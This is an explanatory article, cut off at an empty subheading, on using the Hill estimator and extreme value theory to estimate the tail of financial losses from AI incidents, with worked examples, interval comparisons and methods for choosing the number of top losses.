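# Estimating the tail of AI incident losses with the Hill estimator, and whether data from other domains helps

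## What does a tail index say about severe AI losses?

The tail index, written γ, describes how quickly losses become rarer as they grow larger. Insurers and risk managers use it to reason about events bigger than any on record. A standard way to estimate it is the Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill published in 1975 and which uses the logarithms of the largest losses in a sample. Among AI incidents, such as a chatbot's false claim that drives away a company's customers, only a handful have a known, large financial loss. An estimate of γ from so little data is very uncertain. One possible remedy is to add losses from better-documented fields, such as cyber attacks. Whether that helps depends on what γ measures and how estimates of it go wrong.

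Risk combines how often harmful events happen with how bad they are, and γ concerns only the second. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define AI risk in this two-part way. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take from insurance a formula that keeps the parts separate, the compound Poisson model. The total loss over a period t is

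X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) counts the events and each Z is the size of one loss. The tail index belongs to Z. It carries no information about how many incidents next year will bring.

The frequency and size of losses can move in opposite directions. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use of the technology grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They call the data noisy. The largest losses appear to have grown. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy; by 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over AI search results that it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

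### Heavy tails and the Pareto distribution

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large losses stay likely enough to matter. The model case is the Pareto distribution. Above a threshold u, the chance that a loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−1/γ), for x ≥ u.

Each tenfold increase in the loss divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor, 10^(1/γ), whether the increase is from $10 million to $100 million or from $100 million to $1 billion. A larger γ means a smaller factor and a heavier tail. Much of the literature reports α = 1/γ instead, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

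| γ | Chance of a loss above 10u | Chance of a loss above 100u | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 2u | infinite |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.5 | about 1 in 5 | about 1 in 22 | infinite | infinite |

Carpenter and colleagues start from the simplest choice for the size of a loss, the exponential distribution, which has a light tail (γ = 0). If its average excess over the threshold is u, the same as in the Pareto case with γ = 0.5, then the chance of a loss above 10u is about 1 in 8,100 instead of 1 in 100, and a loss of 100u is practically impossible.

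Some AI law concerns losses that far into the tail. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53, the state's law on developers of the most advanced AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If AI losses above $10 million follow a Pareto distribution, the 100u column of the table gives the chance that such a loss also exceeds $1 billion. That chance rises by a factor of more than 400 between γ = 0.5 and γ = 1.5.

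### Infinite moments and misleading averages

The last two columns of the table follow from a rule for the Pareto distribution in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024). The nth moment (the average of the loss raised to the power n) is infinite exactly when γ is at least 1/n. The variance is therefore infinite when γ is at least 0.5, and the mean is infinite when γ is at least 1.

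Pricing a large risk in separate layers, as insurers do, shows why. For losses above $10 million with γ = 0.5, the layer from $10 million to $100 million costs an average of $9 million per loss, and the layer from $100 million to $1 billion costs $0.9 million. Each further tenfold layer costs a tenth of the one below it, so the total is finite. At γ = 1, every layer costs about $23 million, so the total has no limit. At γ = 1.5, each layer costs more than twice as much as the one below it.

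The world contains a finite amount of money, so no real loss can have an infinite mean. Chen and Wang accept this, but argue that infinite-mean models still fit many records better, and that cutting the tail off at some maximum gives answers that vary with the maximum chosen. In the published estimates they collect, γ is between about 1.4 and 1.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, concede that nobody can be sure any real data set came from an infinite-mean distribution. A γ above 1 is best read as a warning that the average loss depends almost entirely on the maximum possible loss.

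Sample averages become unreliable well before γ reaches 1. At γ = 0.9, the true mean exists and equals ten times the threshold, but 92% of losses fall below it. About 45% of samples of ten losses contain no loss above the true mean, so their averages are too low. Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many observations when the variance is finite, 32 times as many at γ = 0.8, and about a thousand times as many at γ = 0.9. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) suggest, as a cautious rule, treating any variable with a γ of 0.4 or more as unforecastable in practice.

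*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that a tail fitted to war casualties implied a mean about 3.5 times the observed average, and that 96% of conflicts with more than 10,000 victims fell below the implied mean. It explains that estimating the tail index is useful because the estimate's errors follow a normal distribution in large samples, whereas the sample average of a power law remains far more erratic, even when the true mean exists.

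For an insurer, a heavy tail creates problems beyond mispriced premiums. Trout and colleagues note that, for a given expected loss, more variable losses require much larger capital buffers, and that diversification stops working if the tail is heavy enough. Chen, Embrechts and Wang prove that for independent Pareto losses with γ of 1 or more, a portfolio holding a tenth of each of ten losses is more likely to exceed any given level above the threshold than a portfolio holding the whole of one. A similar result holds when they cap the losses, provided the cap is high enough, so the problem can remain even though actual losses are finite.

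### Why AI losses might have a heavy tail

Nobody has established that AI losses follow a power law. There are a few mechanisms that give reason to expect one, but some are stronger evidence than others.

The most familiar is shared dependence. Three providers of general-purpose models account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a single defect can affect thousands of businesses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that everyone who relies on the failed model then faces claims at the same moment, and the losses are no longer independent. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand losses at once from an upstream failure. Buying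 from several providers may not help much. In experiments with trading agents built on language models, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated failures than two weak models from the same company.

The effect on γ depends on whether the thousand claims count as one incident or a thousand. Counted as one, they add up to an enormous loss that belongs in the tail. If they are counted separately, each loss may be modest, but the losses are dependent, and the standard theory of tail estimation assumes independence. Concentration makes very large incidents possible, but it does not produce a power law by itself. γ depends on how fast the probability of such incidents falls with size, which market share does not measure.

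For cascades, we can come closer to deriving a power-law tail. Taleb and colleagues point out that a quantity has such a tail if it grows exponentially at a rate drawn from an exponential distribution. The same algebra works for a failure that spreads until someone stops it. Suppose the damage starts at u and grows exponentially at a constant rate g, and the time to containment follows an exponential distribution with mean m. The final damage is then exactly Pareto with γ = g × m. If the damage doubles every hour and containment takes an hour and a half on average, γ is about 1. Faster containment lowers γ, and a guaranteed shutdown after a fixed time caps the loss.

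*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) measured how claims and contradictions spread through groups of language-model agents and found heavy-tailed cascades. A truncated power law fitted them better than a pure one, so the very largest cascades were rarer than a pure power law predicts. Cascade size was measured in reasoning events, not dollars, and even a large cascade may cause no financial loss.

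Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, instead models systems that change abruptly. A control parameter c, such as the computing power behind a system or the intensity of an attack on it, fluctuates at random. While c is below a critical value c*, the system stays near a safe state and the loss is zero. Once c exceeds c*, the safe state disappears, the system jumps to a distant one, and the loss is large. Perrier concludes that the losses have a Pareto-like tail. Whether they do depends on how the loss behaves just past the threshold, and there are two cases.

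Suppose the loss grows with the overshoot, as (c − c*)^q for some positive q. A loss above y then requires an overshoot of at least about y^(1/q), so the loss has a heavy tail only if c already has one. If the overshoot has tail index γ_c, the loss has tail index q × γ_c, and if c is normally distributed, the loss has γ = 0. Suppose instead that the loss grows without bound as c approaches c* from above, as (c − c*)^(−q). A loss above y then occurs when c exceeds c* by less than about y^(−1/q). If c has some probability density at c*, the chance of this is proportional to y^(−1/q) for large y, so the loss is Pareto-like with γ = q, even if c itself has a light tail. Chen and Wang's simplest infinite-mean variable, one divided by a uniform random number between 0 and 1, is an example with γ = 1.

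Perrier's proof conflates the two cases by assuming that the required overshoot shrinks to zero as losses grow, and then using a power law under which it increases. The paper's worked example is a standard form from catastrophe theory in which the new state grows as the square root of the overshoot. It belongs to the first case, so its heavy tail has to come from c. The model also uses no data. It gives conditions under which a threshold would produce a heavy tail, but nobody has shown that AI systems meet them.

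The public record does not settle whether AI losses are heavy-tailed. Trout and colleagues describe the growth of the largest losses as "signs of thickening tails", though elsewhere they say more cautiously that the distribution "could become heavy-tailed". The largest loss tends to rise with the number of incidents even if the tail stays the same, because each incident is another draw from the distribution. For a Pareto distribution, the typical maximum of n losses grows as n^γ, so if incidents double each year for two years, the largest loss typically grows about fourfold when γ = 1. A heavy tail is a reasonable working assumption for AI losses, but only data on those losses can test it.

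### Order statistics, thresholds and error

A statistician first ranks the losses by size. The ranked values are called order statistics, and the largest of them, the upper order statistics, contain most of the information about the tail. Chen and Wang recommend methods based on order statistics over methods based on averages whenever the mean could plausibly be infinite. The usual procedure keeps the k largest losses and uses the next largest as the threshold u.

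What justifies throwing the rest away is a theorem from the 1970s, due to Balkema and de Haan and to Pickands. It concerns the excess of a loss over the threshold, X − u, among losses that pass it. As u rises, the distribution of the excess approaches a generalised Pareto form,

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ),

where σ sets the scale. With σ = γu this is the Pareto formula again. With γ = 0 it becomes the exponential distribution, and with γ below zero the losses have a fixed maximum. The theorem requires a condition on the underlying distribution, but a mild one: Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, described it as holding for "all common continuous distribution functions". So nobody needs a model of ordinary AI losses, the small refunds and wasted hours, in order to study the extreme ones.

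However, the theorem describes a limit and does not determine how high the threshold must be in a given sample. Bocquet-Nouaille, Morio and Bobbia (2025) note in *Variance-reduced extreme value index estimators using control variates in a semi-supervised setting* that a low threshold includes losses that are not extreme, which distort the estimate, while a high one leaves too few losses for a stable estimate.

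Bias is the difference between an estimator's average over many repeated samples and the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so it measures how far estimates typically fall from the true value. Suppose the true γ is 1. An estimator that averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4 has a mean squared error of 0.16. Another that averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a mean squared error of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, so it is better despite its bias. Losses from another field can therefore improve an estimate for AI even if their tail is slightly different, as long as the variance they remove exceeds the squared bias they add.

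## How does the Hill estimator work, and how uncertain is it with ten large losses?

Logarithms turn a Pareto tail into a simpler distribution. Let u be the threshold, and define the log-excess of a loss X as Y = ln(X/u). It is 0 for a loss at the threshold, about 0.69 for a loss twice as large and about 2.3 for one ten times as large. Y exceeds a value y exactly when X exceeds u·e^y, so the Pareto formula gives

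P(Y > y) = (u·e^y / u)^(−1/γ) = e^(−y/γ).

This is the exponential distribution with mean γ, so the average log-excess in a sample is an estimate of γ. It is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed losses most probable. If k log-excesses add up to S, their log-likelihood is −k ln γ − S/γ, which peaks at their average, γ = S/k.

Hill (1975), in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*, derived the estimator by maximum likelihood. According to the course notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator*, he assumed in effect that the power law holds exactly above a known threshold, and left the distribution below it unspecified. In practice nobody knows the right threshold, so the next loss below the k largest takes its place. With the losses ranked from the largest down, X(1) ≥ X(2) ≥ …, the Hill estimator is

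γ̂ = (1/k) × [ln(X(1)/X(k+1)) + ln(X(2)/X(k+1)) + … + ln(X(k)/X(k+1))].

Using a ranked loss as the threshold, rather than a fixed sum such as $10 million, guarantees that exactly k losses lie above it. Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues note that this also gives estimates with a smaller variance.

Real tails are at best approximately Pareto, so the log-excesses are only approximately exponential. *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity* (Boucheron and Thomas, 2015) states that the estimate still converges to γ as the sample grows, provided that the tail approaches a power law and that k also grows while becoming a vanishing share of the sample. This result applies to very large samples, and the sample of AI losses is nowhere near that large.

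### A worked example

In an invented example, the twelve recorded losses, in millions of dollars, are 90, 40, 25, 18, 14, 11, 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. With k = 5, the threshold is the sixth-largest loss, 11.

| Loss ($ million) | Loss divided by 11 | Log-excess |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8.18 | 2.102 |
| 40 | 3.64 | 1.291 |
| 25 | 2.27 | 0.821 |
| 18 | 1.64 | 0.492 |
| 14 | 1.27 | 0.241 |

The log-excesses add up to 4.947, and dividing by k = 5 gives an estimate of about 0.99, just below 1, the point at which the mean becomes infinite. If the $90 million loss is removed and k stays at 5, the threshold drops to $9 million and the estimate to about 0.77. So a single lawsuit missing from the record because it settled in secret could move the estimate by more than a fifth.

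The logarithm reduces the effect of an error in the largest loss. If the true figure were $900 million instead of $90 million, the estimate would rise from 0.99 to 1.45, while the average of the twelve losses would rise from $19 million to $87 million. The estimate is more sensitive to errors in the threshold, the sixth-largest loss, because it enters every term. Doubling the largest loss adds only 0.14 to the estimate, but recording the threshold as $10 million instead of $11 million adds almost 0.10. Changing the currency has no effect because it multiplies every loss by the same factor.

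Some authors use the kth-largest loss as the threshold, as Ishay Weissman did when he derived a nearly identical estimator in 1978. This makes one of the k terms ln(1) = 0. The change hardly matters in a large sample, but with k = 5 it lowers the estimate by a fifth on average. In the invented record, the estimate is 0.75 instead of 0.99. Anyone comparing published estimates from small samples needs to check which version each one uses.

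### The error with five or ten losses

An exponential variable has a standard deviation equal to its mean, here γ. The average of k independent ones therefore has standard deviation γ/√k and variance γ²/k, which is the standard formula for the variance of the Hill estimator. The formula is exact at any k for an exact Pareto tail and approximate in large samples for other heavy tails. The typical error is 45% of γ with five losses above the threshold, 32% with ten, and 10% with a hundred.

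For an exact Pareto tail the whole distribution of the estimate follows. Boucheron and Thomas give a second way of writing the estimator, as the average of the scaled gaps i × ln(X(i)/X(i+1)) for i from 1 to k. For an exact Pareto tail these gaps are independent exponential variables with mean γ, even though the ranked losses themselves are not independent. Their sum has a gamma distribution, and so

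2k × γ̂/γ follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom.

In the invented record, the scaled gaps are 0.81, 0.94, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.21. Five real draws from an exponential distribution with mean 0.99 would usually differ much more, so the evenness of these gaps is not a sign of precision.

The chi-square distribution gives a 95% interval for γ. With k = 5 it has ten degrees of freedom, and 95% of its probability lies between 3.25 and 20.48. The limits for γ are 10 × 0.99/20.48 = 0.48 and 10 × 0.99/3.25 = 3.05. At the lower limit, the losses have a finite mean and variance. At the upper limit, the tail is much heavier than in any of the published estimates for cyber losses or nuclear accidents that Chen and Wang collected.

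Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, call a finite expected loss a necessary condition for insurability. Five losses are rarely enough to show whether the expected loss is finite, because the estimate would have to be below 0.32 or above 2.05 for the whole interval to lie on one side of 1. With ten losses, it would have to be below 0.48 or above 1.71. For the interval to exclude an infinite expected loss, an estimate of 0.7 would need at least 36 losses above the threshold, and an estimate of 0.9 would need about 365.

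Many textbooks and software packages use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, γ̂ ± 1.96 × γ̂/√k. Li and Qi (2019), in *Adjusted Empirical Likelihood Method for the Tail Index of A Heavy-Tailed Distribution*, report that this interval has "a very poor coverage probability" when k is small, meaning that it contains the true value less often than it should. They prefer a rearranged version, from γ̂/(1 + 1.96/√k) to γ̂/(1 − 1.96/√k), which comes from using the unknown γ in the standard error instead of its estimate. The table compares the three intervals for the invented record. The last column gives the coverage when the tail is exactly Pareto and k = 5.

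| 95% interval | Lower limit | Upper limit | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (chi-square) | 0.48 | 3.05 | 95% |
| Simple normal | 0.12 | 1.86 | 87% |
| Rearranged normal | 0.53 | 8.0 | 96% |

Nearly all of the 13% of simple intervals that miss the true value are too low, meaning that the true tail is heavier than they allow. The standard error is proportional to the estimate, so when the estimate is too low, the standard error is too small and the interval stops short of the true value. With ten losses, coverage is still only about 90%. The rearranged interval avoids this problem, but its upper limit is too loose to be useful at k = 5, and it has no upper limit with three or fewer losses. Li and Qi recommend a third method, adjusted empirical likelihood, which generally gave shorter intervals in their simulations. They tested it on samples of 1,000 with k of 10 or more. For a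 handful of losses, the exact interval is the sensible choice if one accepts the Pareto assumption.

That assumption matters because the Hill estimator returns a positive number for any set of distinct positive losses. If twelve losses came from an exponential distribution, whose tail index is 0, the estimate with k = 5 would average about 0.7, whatever the distribution's mean. An estimate of that size is therefore not evidence of a heavy tail in so small a sample. The interval of 0.48 to 3.05 covers only sampling variation. It leaves out any error in the assumed shape, and it treats k as fixed even though the estimate changes with k.

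### From the tail index to an extreme loss

An insurer or regulator usually wants γ for a further purpose, such as finding the loss that only one incident in a thousand would exceed. The usual method is one that Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, trace to Weissman's 1978 paper. Of n recorded losses, a share k/n lies above the threshold u = X(k+1). Beyond it, the Pareto formula puts the chance of a loss above x at (k/n) × (x/u)^(−1/γ). Setting this equal to a small probability p and solving for x gives

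x(p) = X(k+1) × (k/(np))^γ̂.

Texts that rank losses from the smallest up write the threshold as X(n−k). The probability p applies to each loss, not to each year.

Because γ̂ is an exponent, an error in it has a larger effect on the estimated loss the further we extrapolate. Suppose there are 100 losses, k = 10 and p = 0.001. Then k/(np) = 100, so if γ̂ = 1, the estimated one-in-a-thousand loss is 100 times the threshold. The 95% interval for γ runs from 0.585 to 2.085, so the multiplier runs from 100^0.585, about 15, to 100^2.085, about 15,000. If the threshold is $10 million, the 95% interval for the one-in-a-thousand loss is about $150 million to $150 billion.

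The result for the invented record is worse. The estimated loss that one incident in a hundred would exceed is about $440 million, with an interval from $67 million to $950 billion. The lower end is less than the largest loss already in the record. Without the $90 million loss, the central estimate falls to about $170 million. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume that exactly five-twelfths of all future losses would exceed the threshold.

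It helps somewhat to estimate the probability of exceeding a given loss instead of the size of an extreme loss. Using the invented record, the estimated probability that an incident causes a loss above $1 billion, the damage figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk, is about 1 in 230, with an interval from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 11. The ends of that interval still differ by a factor of about 2,500, but the result is less likely to be absurd because a probability can't exceed 1, while an estimate of an extreme loss has no upper limit.

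Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, compared how many observations such an extrapolation and simple counting need to estimate a tail probability to within 10%, with 95% confidence. For an event with probability 0.001, counting needs roughly 480,000 observations. If the distribution is exactly Pareto with a known threshold, their formula gives fewer than 40,000 for the extrapolation, and its advantage grows as the event becomes rarer.

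The advantage disappeared when they assumed less. For data from a generalised Pareto distribution, which has an extra scale parameter, estimating any probability of about one in a million or higher took more observations by fitting the tail than by counting. In another test, with a distribution whose tail only approaches a power law, the fitted probability was still more than 10% off after more than a billion observations. Counting isn't an alternative for AI losses, because it would put the chance of a loss larger than any on record at zero, and most decisions about AI risk can tolerate errors much larger than 10%. Even so, the results of Ahn and colleagues suggest that extreme value theory shouldn't be relied on for precise answers from small samples.

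### Erring on the side of a heavy tail

Gösgens and colleagues argue that underestimating γ is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the estimate is too low, the calculated chance of a catastrophe can be too low by orders of magnitude, and a dike or insurance reserve based on it will be weaker than intended. If the estimate is too high, the dike or reserve will be safe but more expensive than necessary. The error in the calculated chance grows with the size of the loss. If the true γ is 1 and the estimate is 0.8, the calculated chance is about three times too low for a loss 100 times the threshold, and ten times too low for a loss 10,000 times the threshold.

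The ordinary Hill estimator does not protect against this. For an exact Pareto tail, it falls below the true γ slightly more than half the time. To reduce this risk, Gösgens and colleagues study dividing the estimate by 1 − θ, where θ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. They work with α = 1/γ, so the margin lowers their estimate of α. The table below gives the chance that the adjusted estimate of γ is still too low for an exact Pareto tail, with the (k+1)th-largest loss as the threshold.

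| Margin θ | Estimate multiplied by | Still too low, k = 5 | Still too low, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 56% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 27% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 11% | 3% |

For large k, they prove that this chance shrinks roughly as e^(−k·f(θ)), where f(θ) = −θ − ln(1 − θ), and that the result holds for every tail that approaches a power law. They also prove that no other estimator that uses the same k losses, and gives the same answer in dollars as in euros, can make the chance shrink faster than the rescaled estimator does without a larger bias. With ten losses, the formula is only a rough guide. At θ = 0.5 it gives 15%, while the exact chance is 3%.

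Rescaling the Hill estimate adds no information. For an exact Pareto tail, the upper limit of the chi-square interval is also a rescaled Hill estimate, with a factor of 2.09 at k = 10. The new result is the proof that no cleverer use of the same losses can improve on this crude correction. But with θ fixed at 0.5, the correction leaves a permanent bias, and the estimate converges to twice the true γ as data accumulates. For it to converge to the true γ, the margin has to shrink as k grows, which weakens the guarantee.

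A large margin is expensive when k is small. In the example with 100 losses, doubling the estimate from 1 to 2 raises the one-in-a-thousand loss from 100 to 10,000 times the threshold. The extra cost may be tolerable for a dike. But an insurer that had to hold a hundred times the capital would probably refuse to sell the policy, and the businesses that wanted it would bear the risk themselves. So the case for a large margin is stronger for designing a safeguard than for setting a premium.

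Gösgens and colleagues point out that two distributions can agree up to some very high level and have different tails beyond it. A sample will almost never contain a loss from beyond that level, so no estimator can tell the two distributions apart. They show that only a useless estimator, one whose value for γ grows without limit whatever the data, can have a guarantee that holds equally for all heavy-tailed distributions. Their own guarantee holds for each distribution separately once the sample is large enough, and how large depends on the unknown tail.

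### The objection that losses have a ceiling

A power law sets no upper limit on losses, although real losses have one. With γ = 1, a loss that has reached $500 billion has an even chance of passing $1 trillion, and the same chance applies to each further doubling, even beyond the total wealth of the world. Critics conclude that a power law must overstate the far tail. The invented record seems to confirm this, since its interval allows for one incident in a hundred costing more than $950 billion.

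*Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) attributes ceilings in insurance to the limits written into a policy or a reinsurance treaty, and to physical limits such as the value of the insured buildings. It also gives a stronger form of the objection, which is that a Pareto distribution that stops at a fixed maximum has a tail index of −1 in the strict sense, because losses very close to the maximum are spread almost evenly. The Hill estimator can only return positive numbers, so with enough data near the ceiling, it would be estimating a positive tail index that the distribution does not have.

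Even if losses have a ceiling, nobody observes losses near it, and a power law can describe the range below it well. Suppose γ = 1, the threshold is $10 million and no loss can exceed $10 billion. A loss above the threshold has about a 1 in 111 chance of exceeding $1 billion, compared with 1 in 100 if there were no ceiling. The difference is large only near the ceiling. The chance of exceeding $5 billion is about 1 in 1,000 with the ceiling and 1 in 500 without it. A policy limit has even less effect, because it caps the payment on a large loss but does not prevent the loss. The chance of a payment above any amount below the limit stays the same.

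The reply is weaker for very heavy tails. At a tenth of the maximum loss, a ceiling lowers the chance of a larger loss by about 10% if γ = 1, but by nearly half if γ = 3. The reply therefore does little to defend estimates based on the upper end of a wide interval for γ, which a conservative margin raises further. The critics are right about those estimates, and an extrapolated loss needs to be checked against the most that anyone could lose.

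Statisticians can build the ceiling on losses into the estimate. Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska (2006), in *Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution*, derive a maximum-likelihood estimate for a Pareto tail that stops at a maximum, using only the largest observations, as the Hill estimator does. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, consider losses with a limit so high that their mean can appear infinite in the data. They remove the limit with a smooth logarithmic transformation, estimate the tail by the usual methods, and then reverse the transformation to get a finite mean for the original losses.

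Ten losses are too few to estimate a maximum loss or even to detect that one exists. In the example with a $10 billion maximum, the average log-excess is 0.993 instead of 1, a difference much smaller than the standard error of about 0.3. The chance that even one of ten losses above the threshold exceeds $1 billion is about 9%, so a statistical test for truncation would have almost no data near the maximum. The maximum has to come from outside the record, for example from a policy limit or the assets of the company that would have to pay. For a failure in one model that thousands of businesses use, neither figure bounds the total loss, and any maximum would be much higher and much harder to estimate.

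## How many of the largest losses should be used?

The Hill estimate depends on k, the number of losses above the threshold. In the invented record of twelve losses, the estimate rises with each increase in k, from 0.81 at k = 1 to 1.47 at k = 11. It passes 1, the value at which the mean becomes infinite, between k = 5 and k = 6. Using the eight largest losses instead of the three largest would therefore change an analyst's estimate of the average loss from finite to infinite.

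| k | Threshold ($ million) | Estimate of γ | 95% interval if the tail is exactly Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 0.91 | 0.38 to 4.42 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.99 | 0.48 to 3.05 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.14 | 0.63 to 2.65 |
| 11 | 3 | 1.47 | 0.88 to 2.95 |

A larger k lowers the variance but brings in ordinary losses, which need not follow the power law, and these bias the estimate.

The rise in the estimates may be due to chance. For an exact Pareto tail, the difference between the estimates at k = 3 and k = 8 has a standard deviation of γ√(1/3 − 1/8), or about 0.46γ. The observed difference is only 0.23. So we can't tell from this record whether the estimates at large k are biased or the ones at small k are just noisy.

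### How quickly a tail approaches a power law

Let U(t) be the loss that one incident in t exceeds, so that U(100) is the one-in-a-hundred loss. For an exact Pareto tail, U(tx)/U(t) equals x^γ at every level t. Other heavy tails only approach this ratio. The second-order condition, as Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2021), in *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*, state it, requires the discrepancy to take a regular form when t is large:

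U(tx)/U(t) − x^γ ≈ A(t) × x^γ × (x^ρ − 1)/ρ.

Here A(t) measures how far the tail still is from a power law at level t. It shrinks roughly as t^ρ, where the second-order parameter ρ is zero or negative. Going ten times further into the tail divides A(t) by ten if ρ = −1, but only by about three if ρ = −0.5.

The bias of the Hill estimator follows from this. With k of n losses above the threshold, the threshold is close to U(n/k), and the log-excess of a larger loss U(xn/k) is about γ ln x + A(n/k)(x^ρ − 1)/ρ. The Hill estimator is the average of these log-excesses. Over the losses above the threshold, ln x averages 1 and x^ρ averages 1/(1−ρ), so the first term gives γ and the second gives the bias, A(n/k)/(1−ρ).

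Even a deductible can create such a bias. Suppose losses follow an exact Pareto distribution with γ = 1 above $1 million, but an insurer records only the amount above a $1 million deductible. The chance that a recorded amount exceeds x million dollars is 1/(1 + x). The tail index is still 1, but A(t) is about 1/t, so ρ = −1. If the insurer uses the largest 27 of 100 recorded amounts, the formula gives an upward bias of 13.5%. The exact bias is about 17%, which differs because the formula is an approximation for high thresholds.

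Some tails converge much more slowly. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) fitted the generalised Pareto form to a million simulated losses above various thresholds. For a distribution with γ = 1 and density ln(x)/x², the fitted γ was 1.17 with the threshold at the top fifth of losses and still 1.11 at the top hundredth. For a lognormal distribution, whose tail index is 0, the fitted γ was 0.28 and 0.22 at the same thresholds.

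The extrapolation can be accurate even when γ is wrong. In the first of those examples, with the threshold set to keep the largest fifth of losses, extrapolating with the true γ of 1 gave a one-in-a-thousand loss about half the correct size. The fitted value of 1.17 gave one only 11% too large, because it described the tail better over the range of the extrapolation. Belzile and Davison therefore judge thresholds by the estimates of extreme losses they produce, and consider it unwise to focus on the limiting γ. *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011) makes the related point that a bias may be unacceptable in an insurance premium but tolerable in a risk measure if it reduces the variance enough.

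### The value of k with the smallest error

Adding the variance to the squared bias gives the approximate mean squared error,

γ²/k + [A(n/k)/(1−ρ)]².

Daouia and colleagues describe A(t) = γβt^ρ as a mild assumption that most common heavy-tailed models satisfy. The constant β sets the size of the departure from a power law. With this form, the error becomes γ² × [1/k + β²(n/k)^(2ρ)/(1−ρ)²]. Setting its derivative with respect to k to zero gives

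k = [(1−ρ)² × n^(−2ρ) / (−2ρβ²)]^(1/(1−2ρ)).

The best k does not depend on the tail index γ, because the standard error and the bias are both proportional to γ. For n = 100 and β = 1, the best k is about 27 if ρ = −1 and 15 if ρ = −0.5. The table gives the typical error as a share of γ.

| k (of 100 losses) | Error if ρ = −1 | Error if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 47% |
| 10 | 32% | 38% |
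| 15 | 27% | 37% |
| 27 | 24% | 40% |
| 50 | 29% | 49% |

The error changes little near its minimum, so a moderately wrong k adds little to it. For example, using 15 losses when 27 would be best raises the error from 24% to 27%. More data reduces the error slowly. Halving the smallest achievable error takes eight times as many recorded losses if ρ = −1, and sixteen times as many if ρ = −0.5.

The estimate is still biased at the k that minimises mean squared error. The squared bias there is half the variance if ρ = −1 and equal to the variance if ρ = −0.5. An interval that allows only for variance is therefore centred in the wrong place. In large samples, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true γ about 89% of the time if ρ = −1 and 83% of the time if ρ = −0.5.

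For the twelve-loss record with β = 1, the formula gives a best k of about 7 if ρ = −1 and 5 if ρ = −0.5. The corresponding estimates of γ are 1.13 and 0.99, on opposite sides of 1. The value of β is no better known than that of ρ, and it also affects the best k. With 100 losses and ρ = −1, raising β from 1 to 3 lowers the best k from 27 to 13. Software can estimate both parameters, but Belzile and Davison find that estimates of ρ are usually "far too noisy to be useful". They report more stable results from methods that fix ρ at a negative value, commonly −1, even when that value is wrong.

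### Selection methods

Statisticians have proposed dozens of ways to choose k from the data. The simplest is to look at a Hill plot, which shows the estimate at every k, and find a level stretch where the variance has fallen and the bias is still small. Belzile and Davison call this notoriously difficult because the line moves much like a random walk. They recommend plotting k on a logarithmic scale, which gives more room to the small values. The AltHill plot also rescales k, and *On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* (2014) cites a proof that this plot is more accurate when the tail is not exactly Pareto.

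The twelve-loss record has no level stretch. With a few dozen losses, a level stretch can easily appear by chance, because neighbouring estimates share nearly all their data. The thirtieth loss, for example, contributes only a thirtieth of the average. Automating the search for a level stretch does not solve this problem. One rule takes the largest k for which 90% of the next few estimates of α stay within 0.3 of the estimate at k. When Belzile and Davison applied it to rainfall in Padua, the chosen k fell from 54 to 20 after they excluded values of k above 1,000.

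According to *Subsampling Extremes* (2012), Hill proposed increasing k until just before the gaps between ranked log losses fail a test for an exponential distribution. Tails depart from a power law gradually, so the test usually detects the departure too late and k comes out too large. In the twelve-loss record, the first five scaled gaps average 0.99 and the other six average 1.87. An exact Pareto tail would produce a ratio at least that large about 16% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level would keep all eleven gaps and give an estimate of 1.47.

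#### Minimising the distance to a fitted tail

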